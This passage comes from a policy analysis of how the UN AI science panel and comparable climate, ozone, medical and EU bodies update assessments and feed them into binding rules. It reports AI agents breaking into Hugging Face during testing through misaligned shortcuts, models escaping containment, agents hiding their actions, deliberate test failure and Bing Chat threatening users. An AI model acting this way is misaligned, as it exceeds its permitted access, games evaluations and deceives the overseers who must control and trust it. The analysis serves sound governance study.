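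OpenAI gave a fuller account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and METR published an independent investigation the same day. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* on 21 September, 62 days after OpenAI's first disclosure and 26 days after the fuller account. If the panel had waited for the report due in May 2027, its response would have come about ten months after the first disclosure.

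For 36 of the 62 days, the panel had little to assess. It was probably right to wait, because the explanation changed. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that models had caused the intrusion by resorting to misaligned strategies, ones their developers did not want, to solve hard tasks. A brief written in July would probably have missed this, and governments might have concluded that they needed only better network security.

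The panel found that more capable agents may be better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do, and that stopping these agents does not show that people can control stronger ones. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. In keeping with its non-prescriptive mandate, it described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage risk but did not recommend any of their methods.

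The publicity was less restrained. In its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The UN's news service then ran the story under the headline "UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance" (reproduced by Global Issues, 2026), although the panel had made no recommendations. The release came out as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. That was a good time to get their attention, but it may also have affected how long the panel took.

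The panel labelled the brief an "advance unedited version" and promised to post revisions at the same address, with earlier versions listed below. This is a sensible way to publish early because readers can cite a dated text and later see what the panel changed.

### The critics of the brief

Fifteen days later, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objected to the panel's choice of this incident as its first case and asked why the panel had treated it as a problem with AI agents. The paper described the incident as a familiar failure of secure design and company oversight that happened to involve agents.

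Their second objection was that the brief shifted blame from the company to the model. If a developer gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few rules, harmful shortcuts are the logical result. They also disliked the panel's use of human terms to describe the agents. The panel had explained that words such as "cheat" and "try" were shorthand for observable behaviour, but it also wrote that some agents "willingly" risked getting no reward for the benefit of the group, which attributes a motive to them.

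Third, the critics wanted more attention to legal liability, which they think justifies action without relying on disputed predictions of catastrophe. The panel had discussed liability but noted that it is hard to establish what caused the harm, what counts as reasonable care, and who pays for losses too large for one firm. Tucker and colleagues also complained of the panel's "structural opacity", as members of the same research group had in July.

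The critics are right about the language. An assessment that governments will translate and quote should avoid words like "willingly". Their argument about blame is weaker, because the panel named neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson in its press release. The critics and the panel mainly disagree about whether good security would have been enough. The critics' account of agents taking harmful shortcuts to a fixed goal is close to the panel's explanation that training can reward behaviour nobody wanted. If so, agents trained the same way may look for gaps in better defences too, and making OpenAI pay for the damage would not by itself show how to train them differently.

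The choice of case is easy to defend, since OpenAI calls the intrusion the most severe activity of its kind it has identified from its models. But the panel has published no rule for choosing subjects, so readers cannot tell whether it chose this one because of the incident's severity or the members' interests. The panel does not appear to have replied to the critics.

### Living guidelines

Medicine has a more systematic way to stay current, the living systematic review, in which researchers keep searching for new studies and revise the review when a study would change its conclusions. The World Health Organization (WHO) used this approach for *Therapeutics and COVID-19*, its guideline on drug treatments. Researchers kept a running analysis of the trials, and a separate group of clinicians, methodologists and patients turned the results into advice. The group had no fixed schedule and usually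 revised the guideline when a trial might change how doctors treat patients.

The WHO published the first version of its guideline on COVID-19 drugs in September 2020, about ten weeks after a large British trial released data showing that a cheap steroid reduced deaths. On 15 October, the WHO's own trial reported that the antiviral drug remdesivir had little or no effect on hospital patients, and on 20 November the WHO advised against using it. By November 2023 the WHO had published fourteen versions of the guideline, about one every three months.

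The WHO could work this fast partly because each version changed the advice on only a few drugs. Most AI reports are not built to be updated in parts. To copy the method, an AI panel would have to number its main claims, give each its own evidence cut-off date, and revise them separately.

In its guideline, the WHO recommended two antibody treatments, then advised against both in 2022 because they probably no longer worked against newer variants of the virus. Claims about AI safeguards go out of date in much the same way, because a defence that stopped attackers one year may not stop them the next.

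But the method depends on studies that measure the same things. Most trials of COVID-19 drugs counted deaths, so researchers could add a new trial to the existing analysis within days. The method would also work for time horizons, and perhaps for employment. It would work badly for the risk of losing control of AI agents, because the evidence consists of a few incidents and laboratory studies that measured different things. The method also needs a permanent team to find and analyze studies, and 40 unpaid experts with other jobs cannot easily do that work.

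### Special reports

The IPCC publishes special reports on narrower subjects between its main assessments. In December 2015, the governments that adopted the Paris Agreement invited it to report by 2018 on the effects of 1.5°C of global warming. The report came out in October 2018, 34 months later, after two drafts had gone through review and governments had approved the summary line by line.

A special report is much narrower than a full assessment but not much quicker to produce. If AI time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow about 360-fold in 34 months. The IPCC's report was useful because governments had asked the question and set the deadline, so they were waiting for the answer.

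An AI panel could take requests without following the same schedule. The UN Panel writes briefs on issues of concern "as it deems necessary", according to the United Nations. Letting governments propose questions would help the panel learn what they need to decide, as long as it could refuse requests.

### A workable update rule

In July, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said it would update its preliminary report "progressively throughout the year", with briefs on developments as they arose. It did not define what counts as a development. A workable rule would separate figures from events, because figures such as test scores change all the time and nobody needs to deliberate about each change.

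A fixed schedule is enough for updating figures. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same reader can use evidence for about seven months after its cut-off. The newest data in the preliminary report dated from May, so that reader needs new numbers in December. Two or three people could update a table of scores, time horizons and market shares every quarter, giving the date and source of each number, without changing the report's text.

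For events, the panel could publish a short notice first and a brief later.

| | Notice | Brief |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An event casts doubt on a main claim, or forces governments to decide something before the next report | The public evidence now supports an assessment that governments cannot get elsewhere |
| Who decides | An editorial group of five members, within a week | The same group, after asking all members for objections |
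| Least review | Two members who did not write it and two outside specialists, over three days | Outside specialists and governments, over ten days, with comments published |
| Deadline | 14 days after the event becomes public | 60 days after the main evidence becomes public |
| Expiry | After six months, unless the group renews it | When the next full report replaces it |

The panel already has a small editorial group for urgent decisions, which could also decide when to publish an update. Members would have to step aside when an event involved their employer or a company they had invested in. The group would explain each decision in a sentence or two, including decisions not to publish. Such an explanation would have answered critics who asked why the panel chose the OpenAI incident.

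Every document would also need a record of its version number, its evidence cut-off date, the sentences that changed and the reason for each change. Old versions should stay online because a ministry may have based a decision on one of them.

### Running the rule on the cryptography warning

On 2 December 2026, the US government warned of weaknesses that AI companies had found in cryptography (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #87*). Under the rule, the editorial group would have until 9 December to decide whether to publish a notice. It should publish one, because governments have to choose how quickly to replace their encryption and many have no cryptographers to ask. The notice would be due by 16 December and could explain which standards the companies believe are unaffected, what a hurried switch might break, and which systems a country with little money should move first. It would attribute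 the assurance of no immediate threat to the companies and agencies that gave it, and state that the panel had not seen the methods.

The panel should wait to publish a brief, because it could add little of substance while the methods are secret. It might reconsider when somebody publishes an attack or a standards body withdraws an algorithm.

Reviewers would be hard to find, since few of the panel's members seem to specialise in cybersecurity and the cryptographers who know most cannot discuss what they know. The panel would do better to ask specialists who had not been briefed, since a briefed reviewer might reveal confidential information just by objecting to a sentence. The notice would also have to leave out military systems, which are outside the panel's mandate.

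The same rule would have produced a notice on the Hugging Face incident by 4 August, 48 days before the actual brief. The notice would probably have described the incident as a security breach, and the panel would have had to correct that in September. Getting a warning seven weeks earlier seems worth one correction, as long as the notice made clear how little anyone knew.

### How updates can go wrong

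A panel that responds to events will tend to follow the news. The WHO reviewed ivermectin as a COVID-19 treatment in 2021 because the drug was getting public attention, and concluded that doctors should use it for that purpose only in clinical trials. The review was useful because many people were already taking the drug. But attention is a poor measure of importance. News outlets worldwide will cover a break-in at a well-known American company but hardly mention a translation tool that garbles medical instructions in Tigrinya. The panel could correct for this by reserving at least half of its briefs for subjects it had chosen in advance.

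More versions also mean more chances to contradict an earlier one, as the Safety Report already appears to have done. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could complete some coding tasks that take people over two hours. Four months later, the new edition put the figure at about half an hour. A reader who compared the two might conclude that AI had got worse, but the new edition probably just used a stricter standard of success. A version record would prevent this confusion only if the writers also used the same measure in each document.

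Real reversals are less of a problem if the panel explains them. The WHO had advised against remdesivir, but in 2022 it began recommending the drug for some patients with milder COVID-19 because a new trial had shown a benefit. Readers could look up the reason for the change.

The members' time may be the tightest limit. Suppose a brief takes eight members one day a week for eight weeks, or 64 working days. Four briefs a year would take 256 days, more than one person's full-time work for a year, on top of the annual report and without pay. Members whose employers let them use work time would do most of the writing, and the briefs would reflect their interests. Paid staff could do the searching and drafting, as long as the members chose them and directed their work. Until the panel can fund staff, it could probably manage a quarterly table of figures, a few notices and one or two briefs a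 year.

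## Connecting an assessment to binding rules

Governments have no duty to act on the findings of the UN Panel or the Safety Report. In other fields, they have set up ways to turn scientific findings into law, but this often takes longer than writing the assessment. A faster panel therefore helps most where a government has already decided what it will do with the findings.

### What the Geneva meeting did with the report

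A UN Panel report goes first to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its inaugural meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, as did over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Panel's preliminary report had appeared only five days before the meeting. A foreign ministry can hardly read a long report and change its position in that time, so most delegates presumably made the statements they would have made anyway.

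The co-chairs, ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw "emerging convergence": AI offers large benefits as well as risks, many countries lack the computing power and skills to share in the benefits, AI must respect human rights and protect children, and nobody can govern AI alone. A government could accept all four without changing its laws.

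Governments disagreed about more specific matters. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three international lawyers, compares the governments' written statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI "grounded in international human rights law", but Japan, Türkiye and the main bloc of developing countries did not mention human rights. The statements also contained very little about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace or security. The lawyers thought access to AI technology was the subject most likely to produce commitments. The panel's findings on unequal access may therefore influence governments sooner than its warnings about AI agents.

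The Dialogue's meeting in Geneva produced nothing that binds a state. The co-chairs wrote the summary themselves, and the General Assembly, which created the Dialogue, can only make recommendations to governments on a subject like this. A binding rule would need either a treaty, which each state could refuse to join, or a law in each country.

The next Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a more ambitious task. The UN resolution requires its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, to consult governments and "agree on common understandings on priority areas". The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. It will not be binding either, but it would be the first text governments have negotiated in this process. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) advises the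 co-chairs to use the panel's work as a "scientific compass" for these consultations.

That will be difficult if the panel again publishes a few days before the meeting, because most of the bargaining will be over. Until the full report appears, negotiators will have only the September brief and the preliminary report, whose newest data will be a year old in May. If AI time horizons double every four months, they will have grown eightfold in that year. The panel could publish its full report in early March instead. Its evidence would then be about two months older at the meeting, and time horizons would grow about 40% in two months at that rate, but governments would have time to use the report. That seems a good trade-off for a text that may guide UN work for years.

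### Laws that rely on the AI panels

No law or technical standard appears to rely on the UN Panel's findings so far. Five months is too short for this to mean much, since most legislatures take longer than that to pass a bill.

The Safety Report has had more time, because its interim edition came out in May 2024. Its main audience has been a series of international AI summits, whose declarations are not binding. The first full edition appeared about two weeks before the Paris summit of February 2025, where the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration.

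The Safety Report's closest connection to a binding rule is indirect. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, refers in its opening findings to the recommendations of an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened. That group drew on the Safety Report, among many other sources. The report probably helped shape the discussion, but nobody could say which clause of the law would be different without it.

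### Climate: reports inform separate negotiations

The IPCC has no formal power over the climate treaties. It publishes assessments, and governments negotiate separately, on their own timetable. But its reports preceded all three main agreements.

| IPCC report | Agreement that followed | Report to adoption | Report to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment, August 1990 | Framework Convention on Climate Change, May 1992 | About 20 months | 3½ years (March 1994) |
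| Second assessment, December 1995 | Kyoto Protocol, December 1997 | 2 years | 9 years (February 2005) |
| Fifth assessment, completed November 2014 | Paris Agreement, December 2015 | 13 months | 2 years (November 2016) |

The reports came before the treaties, but that does not show they caused them. The science was better by the fourth assessment in 2007 than it had been in 1995, but this did not make agreement easier, and the Copenhagen summit two years later failed to produce a treaty.

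The delays after 1997 also had little to do with science. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by countries with a large share of rich countries' emissions. The United States never ratified it, so it could enter into force only after Russia had joined. Paris went faster, partly because it required less of countries. Each country sets its own target, and the agreement does not legally oblige it to meet that target.

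This arrangement is the closest to the UN Panel's, where governments talk through the Dialogue. It protects the scientists because they do not decide what anyone must do. But unlike the climate negotiators, the Dialogue has no mandate to write a treaty.

### Ozone: assessments that can tighten a treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 links assessment to binding rules much more closely. Article 6 requires member states to assess the treaty's controls at least every four years, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment, and the panels must report within a year of being convened.

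Article 2(9) then lets the member states use these assessments to "adjust" the limits on substances that the treaty already lists, including how much countries may produce or consume and by when. Proposals are due at least six months before the meeting that votes on them. Governments must first seek consensus. If that fails, two thirds of those voting can adopt the change, if they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.

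The decision then binds every member, including any that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the official notice, and no parliament has to ratify it. But adding a new substance to the list requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

Governments meeting in London in June 1990 used both procedures, with the same evidence for each, so comparing the two shows how much time the shortcut saves. The adjustments, which turned a planned halving of the main ozone-depleting chemicals into a complete phase-out, entered into force in March 1991, just over eight months after the meeting. The amendment, which added more chemicals, entered into force in August 1992, more than two years after the meeting.

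The Montreal procedure would be harder to use for AI. Governments can count tonnes of a chemical and multiply them by its effect on the ozone layer. A limit on what AI agents may do has no equally dependable unit. METR's range for a single model's time horizon, for example, runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The procedure is also slow by AI standards, since an adjustment requires six months' notice and then about eight months to take effect. Time horizons that doubled every four months would grow about elevenfold in those 14 months, so an adjustment to a fixed number could be obsolete before it took effect.

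The more basic problem is that governments have no AI treaty to adjust. By joining the Montreal Protocol, its members gave up their right to refuse later changes, but only for a short list of chemicals made by a small industry. The United States and China would give up much more if they let two thirds of the world's governments tighten limits on American and Chinese AI companies.

### The EU: an alert to a regulator

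Article 68 of the EU's AI Act creates a panel of scientific experts to work directly with a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, and help it enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models. The panel advises on how to test models and which of them pose "systemic" risk, and it can warn the office about particular models.

Article 90 sets out the strongest form of warning, a qualified alert. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel may issue one by simple majority if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the act's conditions for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, but the Commission can designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities. The alert must give the relevant facts and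 the panel's reasons.

The Commission may then demand documents, test the model or request changes. If it designates the model as a systemic risk, the developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. An alert gives the Commission a reason to act but does not oblige it to, and a developer has no new duty until the Commission decides.

The panel can request information from a developer only if at least a third of its members support the request, and the AI Office can refuse it.

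The EU took 350 days to choose its experts, even longer than the 140 days the UN took for its Panel. It opened its call for candidates on 16 June 2025 and appointed the 60 members on 1 June 2026. But the EU's conflict-of-interest rules are stricter. A member may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The public can also read members' declarations of interests.

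The scientific panel does not appear to have issued any qualified alert by early December 2026, although it had plenty of material for one that year. The Commission first used its new powers a few weeks after the summer's security incidents, when it demanded information from leading developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting on loss of control. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

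The panel may not have sent an alert because the Commission did not need one to begin. Still, the EU's experts helped write questions that two leading AI companies are legally required to answer. When the UN Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face breach, 18 days before the special meeting, it could only work from what the companies had chosen to disclose.

The act may not cover all such cases. Lawyers dispute how far it applies to the incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). It generally exempts testing before a model's release, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), a member of the EU panel argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The AI Office's safety unit also has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times article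 summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

The UN Panel's most direct route to a binding decision is through the EU panel. Bengio belongs to both, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. He or any other member of the EU panel could propose an alert based on a UN brief, and if a majority agreed, the Commission could act on it without a treaty or a new law. The EU panel's experts could not share information as freely with the UN Panel, because they have signed confidentiality declarations.

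### Why waiting for evidence is a gamble

None of the three arrangements settles how much evidence is enough, so governments still face the evidence dilemma. At the launch of the preliminary report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. The panel itself is not permitted to give such advice. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a commentary from China, concluded that governments should neither wait until the problems are fully exposed nor act hastily without shared evidence. That conclusion does not help governments decide when to act.

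A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, H the harm it would do, and C the cost of a rule that prevents it. Let q be the probability that a real danger does its harm before the government has both obtained the evidence and acted on it. Acting now costs C. Waiting costs nothing if the danger is not real, H if the harm comes first, and C if the rule comes in time, so on average it costs

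p × [qH + (1 − q)C]

Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of being real and would do 50 times as much harm as the rule costs. Waiting to find out whether it is real then has a lower expected cost only if the chance that a real danger does its harm before the rule takes effect is below about 18%. A government that needs several years to legislate could not count on the chance being that low for AI.

But this assumes that an early rule works as well as a later one. If a rule written today would prevent only half the harm, acting now costs C plus the remaining harm, or 3.5C on average. Waiting for a fully effective rule is then cheaper if q is below about 69%. The numbers are invented, but they show that people can agree about the danger and still disagree about timing, because they disagree about how well an early rule would work. The case for waiting is also weaker if the government can easily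 improve an early rule later.

Opponents of early regulation mostly doubt the evidence of danger. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several of them. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants no new kind of regulation until people understand the "marginal risks", the dangers AI adds to those of existing computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from advanced AI, because there are no past cases to check the estimate against. If they are right, p in the formula is little more than a guess.

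Opponents can also point to the EU's experience. According to the New York Times article that Uuk summarises, the AI Act has become "a cautionary tale". Fears about competitiveness have slowed it, and the EU has delayed key rules on high-risk systems. When lawmakers postpone their own law, it may impose costs on companies that have already prepared for it, without protecting anyone.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased toward finding little risk. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also find it easier to measure a model's test scores than its effects on society. And a record without accidents is weak evidence that a new kind of accident won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger, for instance, had completed nine flights before the one that destroyed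 it.

They also compare calls for more evidence to the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation for decades. The comparison fits AI less well than it did when they wrote, because some AI executives have supported a slowdown and tobacco executives did not. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the head of Anthropic had called for one so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed the idea. The argument about biased evidence remains strong, however, and does not depend on anyone's motives.

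The dilemma also applies to evidence about the rules themselves. More than 40 frameworks and guidelines for governing AI exist, but hardly anyone has tested whether they work, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026). Waiting to adopt rules won't produce that evidence, because researchers can study a rule's effects only after someone adopts it.

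### Rules that wait for a capability

A government can decide now what it will require once AI systems reach a stated level of ability. For example, it could require outside security tests for any model that can break into a well-defended company network without help. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on what to do if one does. Governments already use such rules in fiscal policy and disaster planning.

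This approach would suit the UN Panel's non-prescriptive mandate especially well. The panel could report that models had reached a given level, and governments would already have decided the legal consequences, so the findings would matter within days.

It is hard to tell whether a model has reached the level. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposed treaties, describes two problems. The first is that nobody yet knows how to make tests for dangerous abilities valid, reliable and comprehensive. The second is that a model that passes such a test may still not be dangerous in practice, since answering questions about biology is much easier than making a weapon. The review considers a model that fails to be probably safe in that respect, but this is less certain now that models may fail on purpose.

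Most of the proposals in the review base the limit on computing power instead, because regulators can measure it. The proposed limits range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Developers also keep learning to train equally capable models with less computing power, so the limit would need regular revision. Under one proposal, governments would meet in Geneva every year to revise it, while two researchers think it needs revising every couple of months. A standing panel could provide the figures for these revisions, much as the ozone panels do for adjustments.

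A capability rule would also give companies and their governments good reason to put pressure on the panel's 40 members, whose declarations of interests are still secret. At present a company has little to gain by arguing over one sentence in a UN report, but it would have more to gain if that sentence triggered expensive duties. A separate technical body with published rules might be a better judge of whether a model had crossed the capability threshold.

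### Rules that make companies produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules govern how they do it, for instance by requiring them to document and report their work. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but think weak evidence makes process rules more urgent because those rules produce the missing evidence.

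They list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine, China three, and Britain and the United States one each, a government AI institute. Most require little more than paperwork, and large developers had already promised to carry out some of the most demanding.

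In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm, and said that regulation must be based on "empirical evidence and science". A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. His demand for evidence delayed legislation by a year, as critics of such demands would expect, but the resulting law produces evidence. Many researchers who want strong proof before strict rules also support more disclosure, so the two sides are closer on process rules than their general statements suggest.

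However, a reporting duty reveals only what it covers. If the EU's duty doesn't cover break-ins that happen during testing, regulators may continue to learn of the most important incidents from the companies' blogs. The UN Panel would benefit only if some of the reported information became public. Casper and colleagues recommend giving regulators the full documents and the public a redacted version, which would let a panel work from the same basic facts in every country.

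### Acting before there is proof

The precautionary approach reverses the burden of proof. Some proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would make developers show that a model is safe before they may continue, instead of making governments show that it is dangerous. They themselves propose a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would strictly audit models above a computing limit and could halt development if the risks were unacceptable.

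Britain's AI Security Institute says that current tests cannot certify a system as safe, so a strict requirement for proof of safety would amount to a ban on the largest models until tests could do so. The ban would also delay benefits such as better medical screening. Precaution is easiest to justify for irreversible harms, such as losing control of a highly capable system, because proof might come only when the harm happens. Governments can usually correct mistakes about effects on jobs or schools, so the case for gathering evidence first is much stronger there.

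I would start with the reporting rules, since they impose little burden and every other approach depends on the evidence they produce. Capability rules could follow for the few dangers that experts can describe precisely enough to test.

### What a faster panel could change

The value of a faster panel depends on how much delay follows its reports. If an event falls at a random point in the year, an annual report's evidence cut-off comes six months later on average, and publication takes another two months. A notice within two weeks of the event would shorten that eight-month delay by about seven and a half months.

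| What follows the panel's finding | Further delay | Share of the total delay that a faster panel removes |
|---|---|---|
| A new treaty, at the speed of the Paris Agreement | 24 months | 23% |
| An adjustment to an existing treaty, at the speed of London in 1990 | 14 months | 34% |
| An information request from a regulator, as in the EU | Up to 4 months | At least 60% |
| A capability rule already in force | Almost none | Nearly all |

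The first row understates how long treaties take, because negotiations on the Paris Agreement had started well before the IPCC finished its report. The EU row runs from OpenAI's disclosure in July to late November, and an information request is only the start of enforcement. The UN Panel's speed made no difference there, because the AI Office had its own sources and did not have to wait for the brief. A quicker brief would have mattered more to countries without a regulator, but most of them also had no rule to apply.

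The rest of the delay is mainly political. The United States opposes the panel and, according to Uuk, international regulation of AI in general, arguing that it would hurt innovation. President Donald Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, with support from 20 other countries and the EU. All these governments can read the same UN report, so publishing it faster is unlikely to resolve their disagreement. Evidence can still change a government's position, especially after a serious incident, but the leading developers' call for a slowdown had not produced an agreement by early December.

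European officials hope for a global deal now that the American midterm elections are over, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). If governments negotiate one, they should include a clause like Article 2(9), with a much shorter notice period, so that later findings can change the limits without another round of ratification. They would probably agree on that clause more easily at the start, before anyone knows which country's companies the first adjustment would affect.

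## How comparable bodies have kept up with their fields

The international panels on climate, ozone and biodiversity are old enough that some of their findings can be checked against later events. Their records show what expert panels tend to get wrong, how long they take to correct it, and where governments get their information in the meantime. Two earlier international bodies on AI did not last as long, and neither became the regular source of assessments that governments now want.

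### Sea level

The IPCC (2007) projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, depending on emissions. The range did not allow for ice flowing ever faster into the sea from Greenland and Antarctica, although some glaciers there had recently sped up. If the flow grew in proportion to global warming, it would add 10 to 20 centimetres to the top of the range. The IPCC gave that figure only as an example because it thought scientists understood the process too poorly to say how likely such an increase was.

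*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) says the report's authors could have estimated sea-level rise using the existing ice-sheet models and explained their faults, presented several rough estimates, or called their range a probable minimum. Instead, they added up what they could calculate well and assumed that the ice would go on moving much as it already did. Better estimates were on the way, and they had access to some of them, but the papers missed the deadline. Soon after the report was published, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres.

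The IPCC disclosed the omission in a table in *Projected climate change and its impacts*, which describes the figures as "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". But an engineer planning a sea wall could easily overlook those words and take 59 centimetres as the worst case. The IPCC could have called the range a probable minimum without doing new research, and the engineer would then have known which way the figure was likely to be wrong.

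The projections also started from too low a rate. *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave, 2012) found that the sea had risen by 3.2 millimetres a year since 1993, 60% faster than the IPCC's best estimate of 2.0. The faster rise was probably not temporary, because the 2007 report itself contained a similar gap between models and measurements for 1961 to 2003. The middle projections in that report came to about 34 centimetres over the century, and the sea would rise almost that much if it just continued at its recent pace.

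The IPCC raised its sea-level projections by about 60% in 2013, according to Stefan Rahmstorf's *Sea level in the IPCC 6th assessment report (AR6)* (2021). In *The evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* (2022), Slangen, Palmer and colleagues found that the new projections agreed closely with measurements from 2007 to 2018. That is a short test, and several of the researchers had worked on the IPCC's own sea-level chapters, but the measurements are public, so anyone can repeat the comparison. Camargo's *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* reports that regional projections also agree with measurements, within the margin of error, across 96% of the ocean's area.

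The IPCC took six years to correct its main estimate and longer still to deal with the worst case. In 2013 the IPCC had a study in which experts judged how much the ice sheets might add to sea-level rise, but it left the study out because nobody had recorded the experts' reasoning. In 2021 it did use such a study, and wrote that with very high emissions it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100. An American national assessment had included a two-metre scenario four years earlier. Rahmstorf, who helped run one of the expert surveys, compares the old approach to telling people beside a nuclear plant only that it will probably work well, when they would also want to know about a small chance of an explosion.

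According to Slangen and colleagues, the IPCC's 2021 projection of sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions was six centimetres above its 2013 projection but four centimetres below the one in its 2019 special report. Rahmstorf is therefore not quite right that the projections went up with each report from 2013 to 2021. On these figures, the central estimate has become fairly stable, but the worst case remains very uncertain.

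In 1996, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years, and it rose by 9, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. But the IPCC underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated other contributions by at least 1 centimetre. A panel can get a total right partly because its errors cancel out, and it cannot count on that happening again. The 1996 projection was equivalent to about 2.7 millimetres a year, which was closer to the actual rate than the 2.0 millimetres in the next report, although the two projections cover different years.

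### Whether panels play down bad news

Brysse and colleagues think the low sea-level figures are part of a pattern. In their view, scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, and so err "on the side of least drama". They suspect the effect is stronger in groups writing an assessment than in individuals. The earlier studies they reviewed found many underestimates and few overestimates. But Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that those studies used much of the same data and covered only a small share of all climate projections.

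The record is more mixed when it includes the cases where the IPCC was accurate or too high.

| IPCC report | What it projected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Temperature and sea level | Both rose less than projected |
| 1996 | Sea level over 30 years | A rise of 9 cm, against almost 8 cm projected |
| 2001 | Sea level, 1993 to 2011 | 3.2 mm a year, against 2.0 mm projected |
| 2001 and 2007 | Temperature up to 2011 | Close to the central projections |
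| 2007 | Arctic sea ice in summer | Shrank faster than in any of the models |
| 2013 | Sea level, 2007 to 2018 | Close to the central projection |

Global temperature is the best counterexample. Rahmstorf and colleagues removed the short-term effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun from the record, and the remaining warming closely followed the IPCC's central projections. The adjustment makes the match easier to see but hardly affects the long-term trend, which is 0.15°C per decade without it and 0.16°C with it. The IPCC's 2007 statement about hurricanes becoming stronger was also slightly bolder than one made by a group of ten experts three years later.

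In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, Gavin Schmidt (2019) calls the evidence for a bias against drama "weak tea". He thinks the underestimates instead show that scientists prefer what they can calculate to what they can only describe. He adds that plenty of scientists have made dramatic predictions, including some who wrongly expected the Arctic's sea ice to disappear within a few years. In a comment below the article, Rahmstorf mostly agreed with Schmidt but thought that such scientists were exceptions. He also argued that writing by consensus pulls a report toward what most of its authors can accept.

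Schmidt's explanation fits the table better. If scientists mainly avoided alarming conclusions, they should have projected too little warming as well. Instead, the largest errors involve ice, where the models left out processes that would speed up the loss. Similarly, none of the IPCC's projections up to 2007 counted the carbon that permafrost might release as it thaws, though permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. Such omissions make projections too low whether or not scientists are avoiding alarming conclusions.

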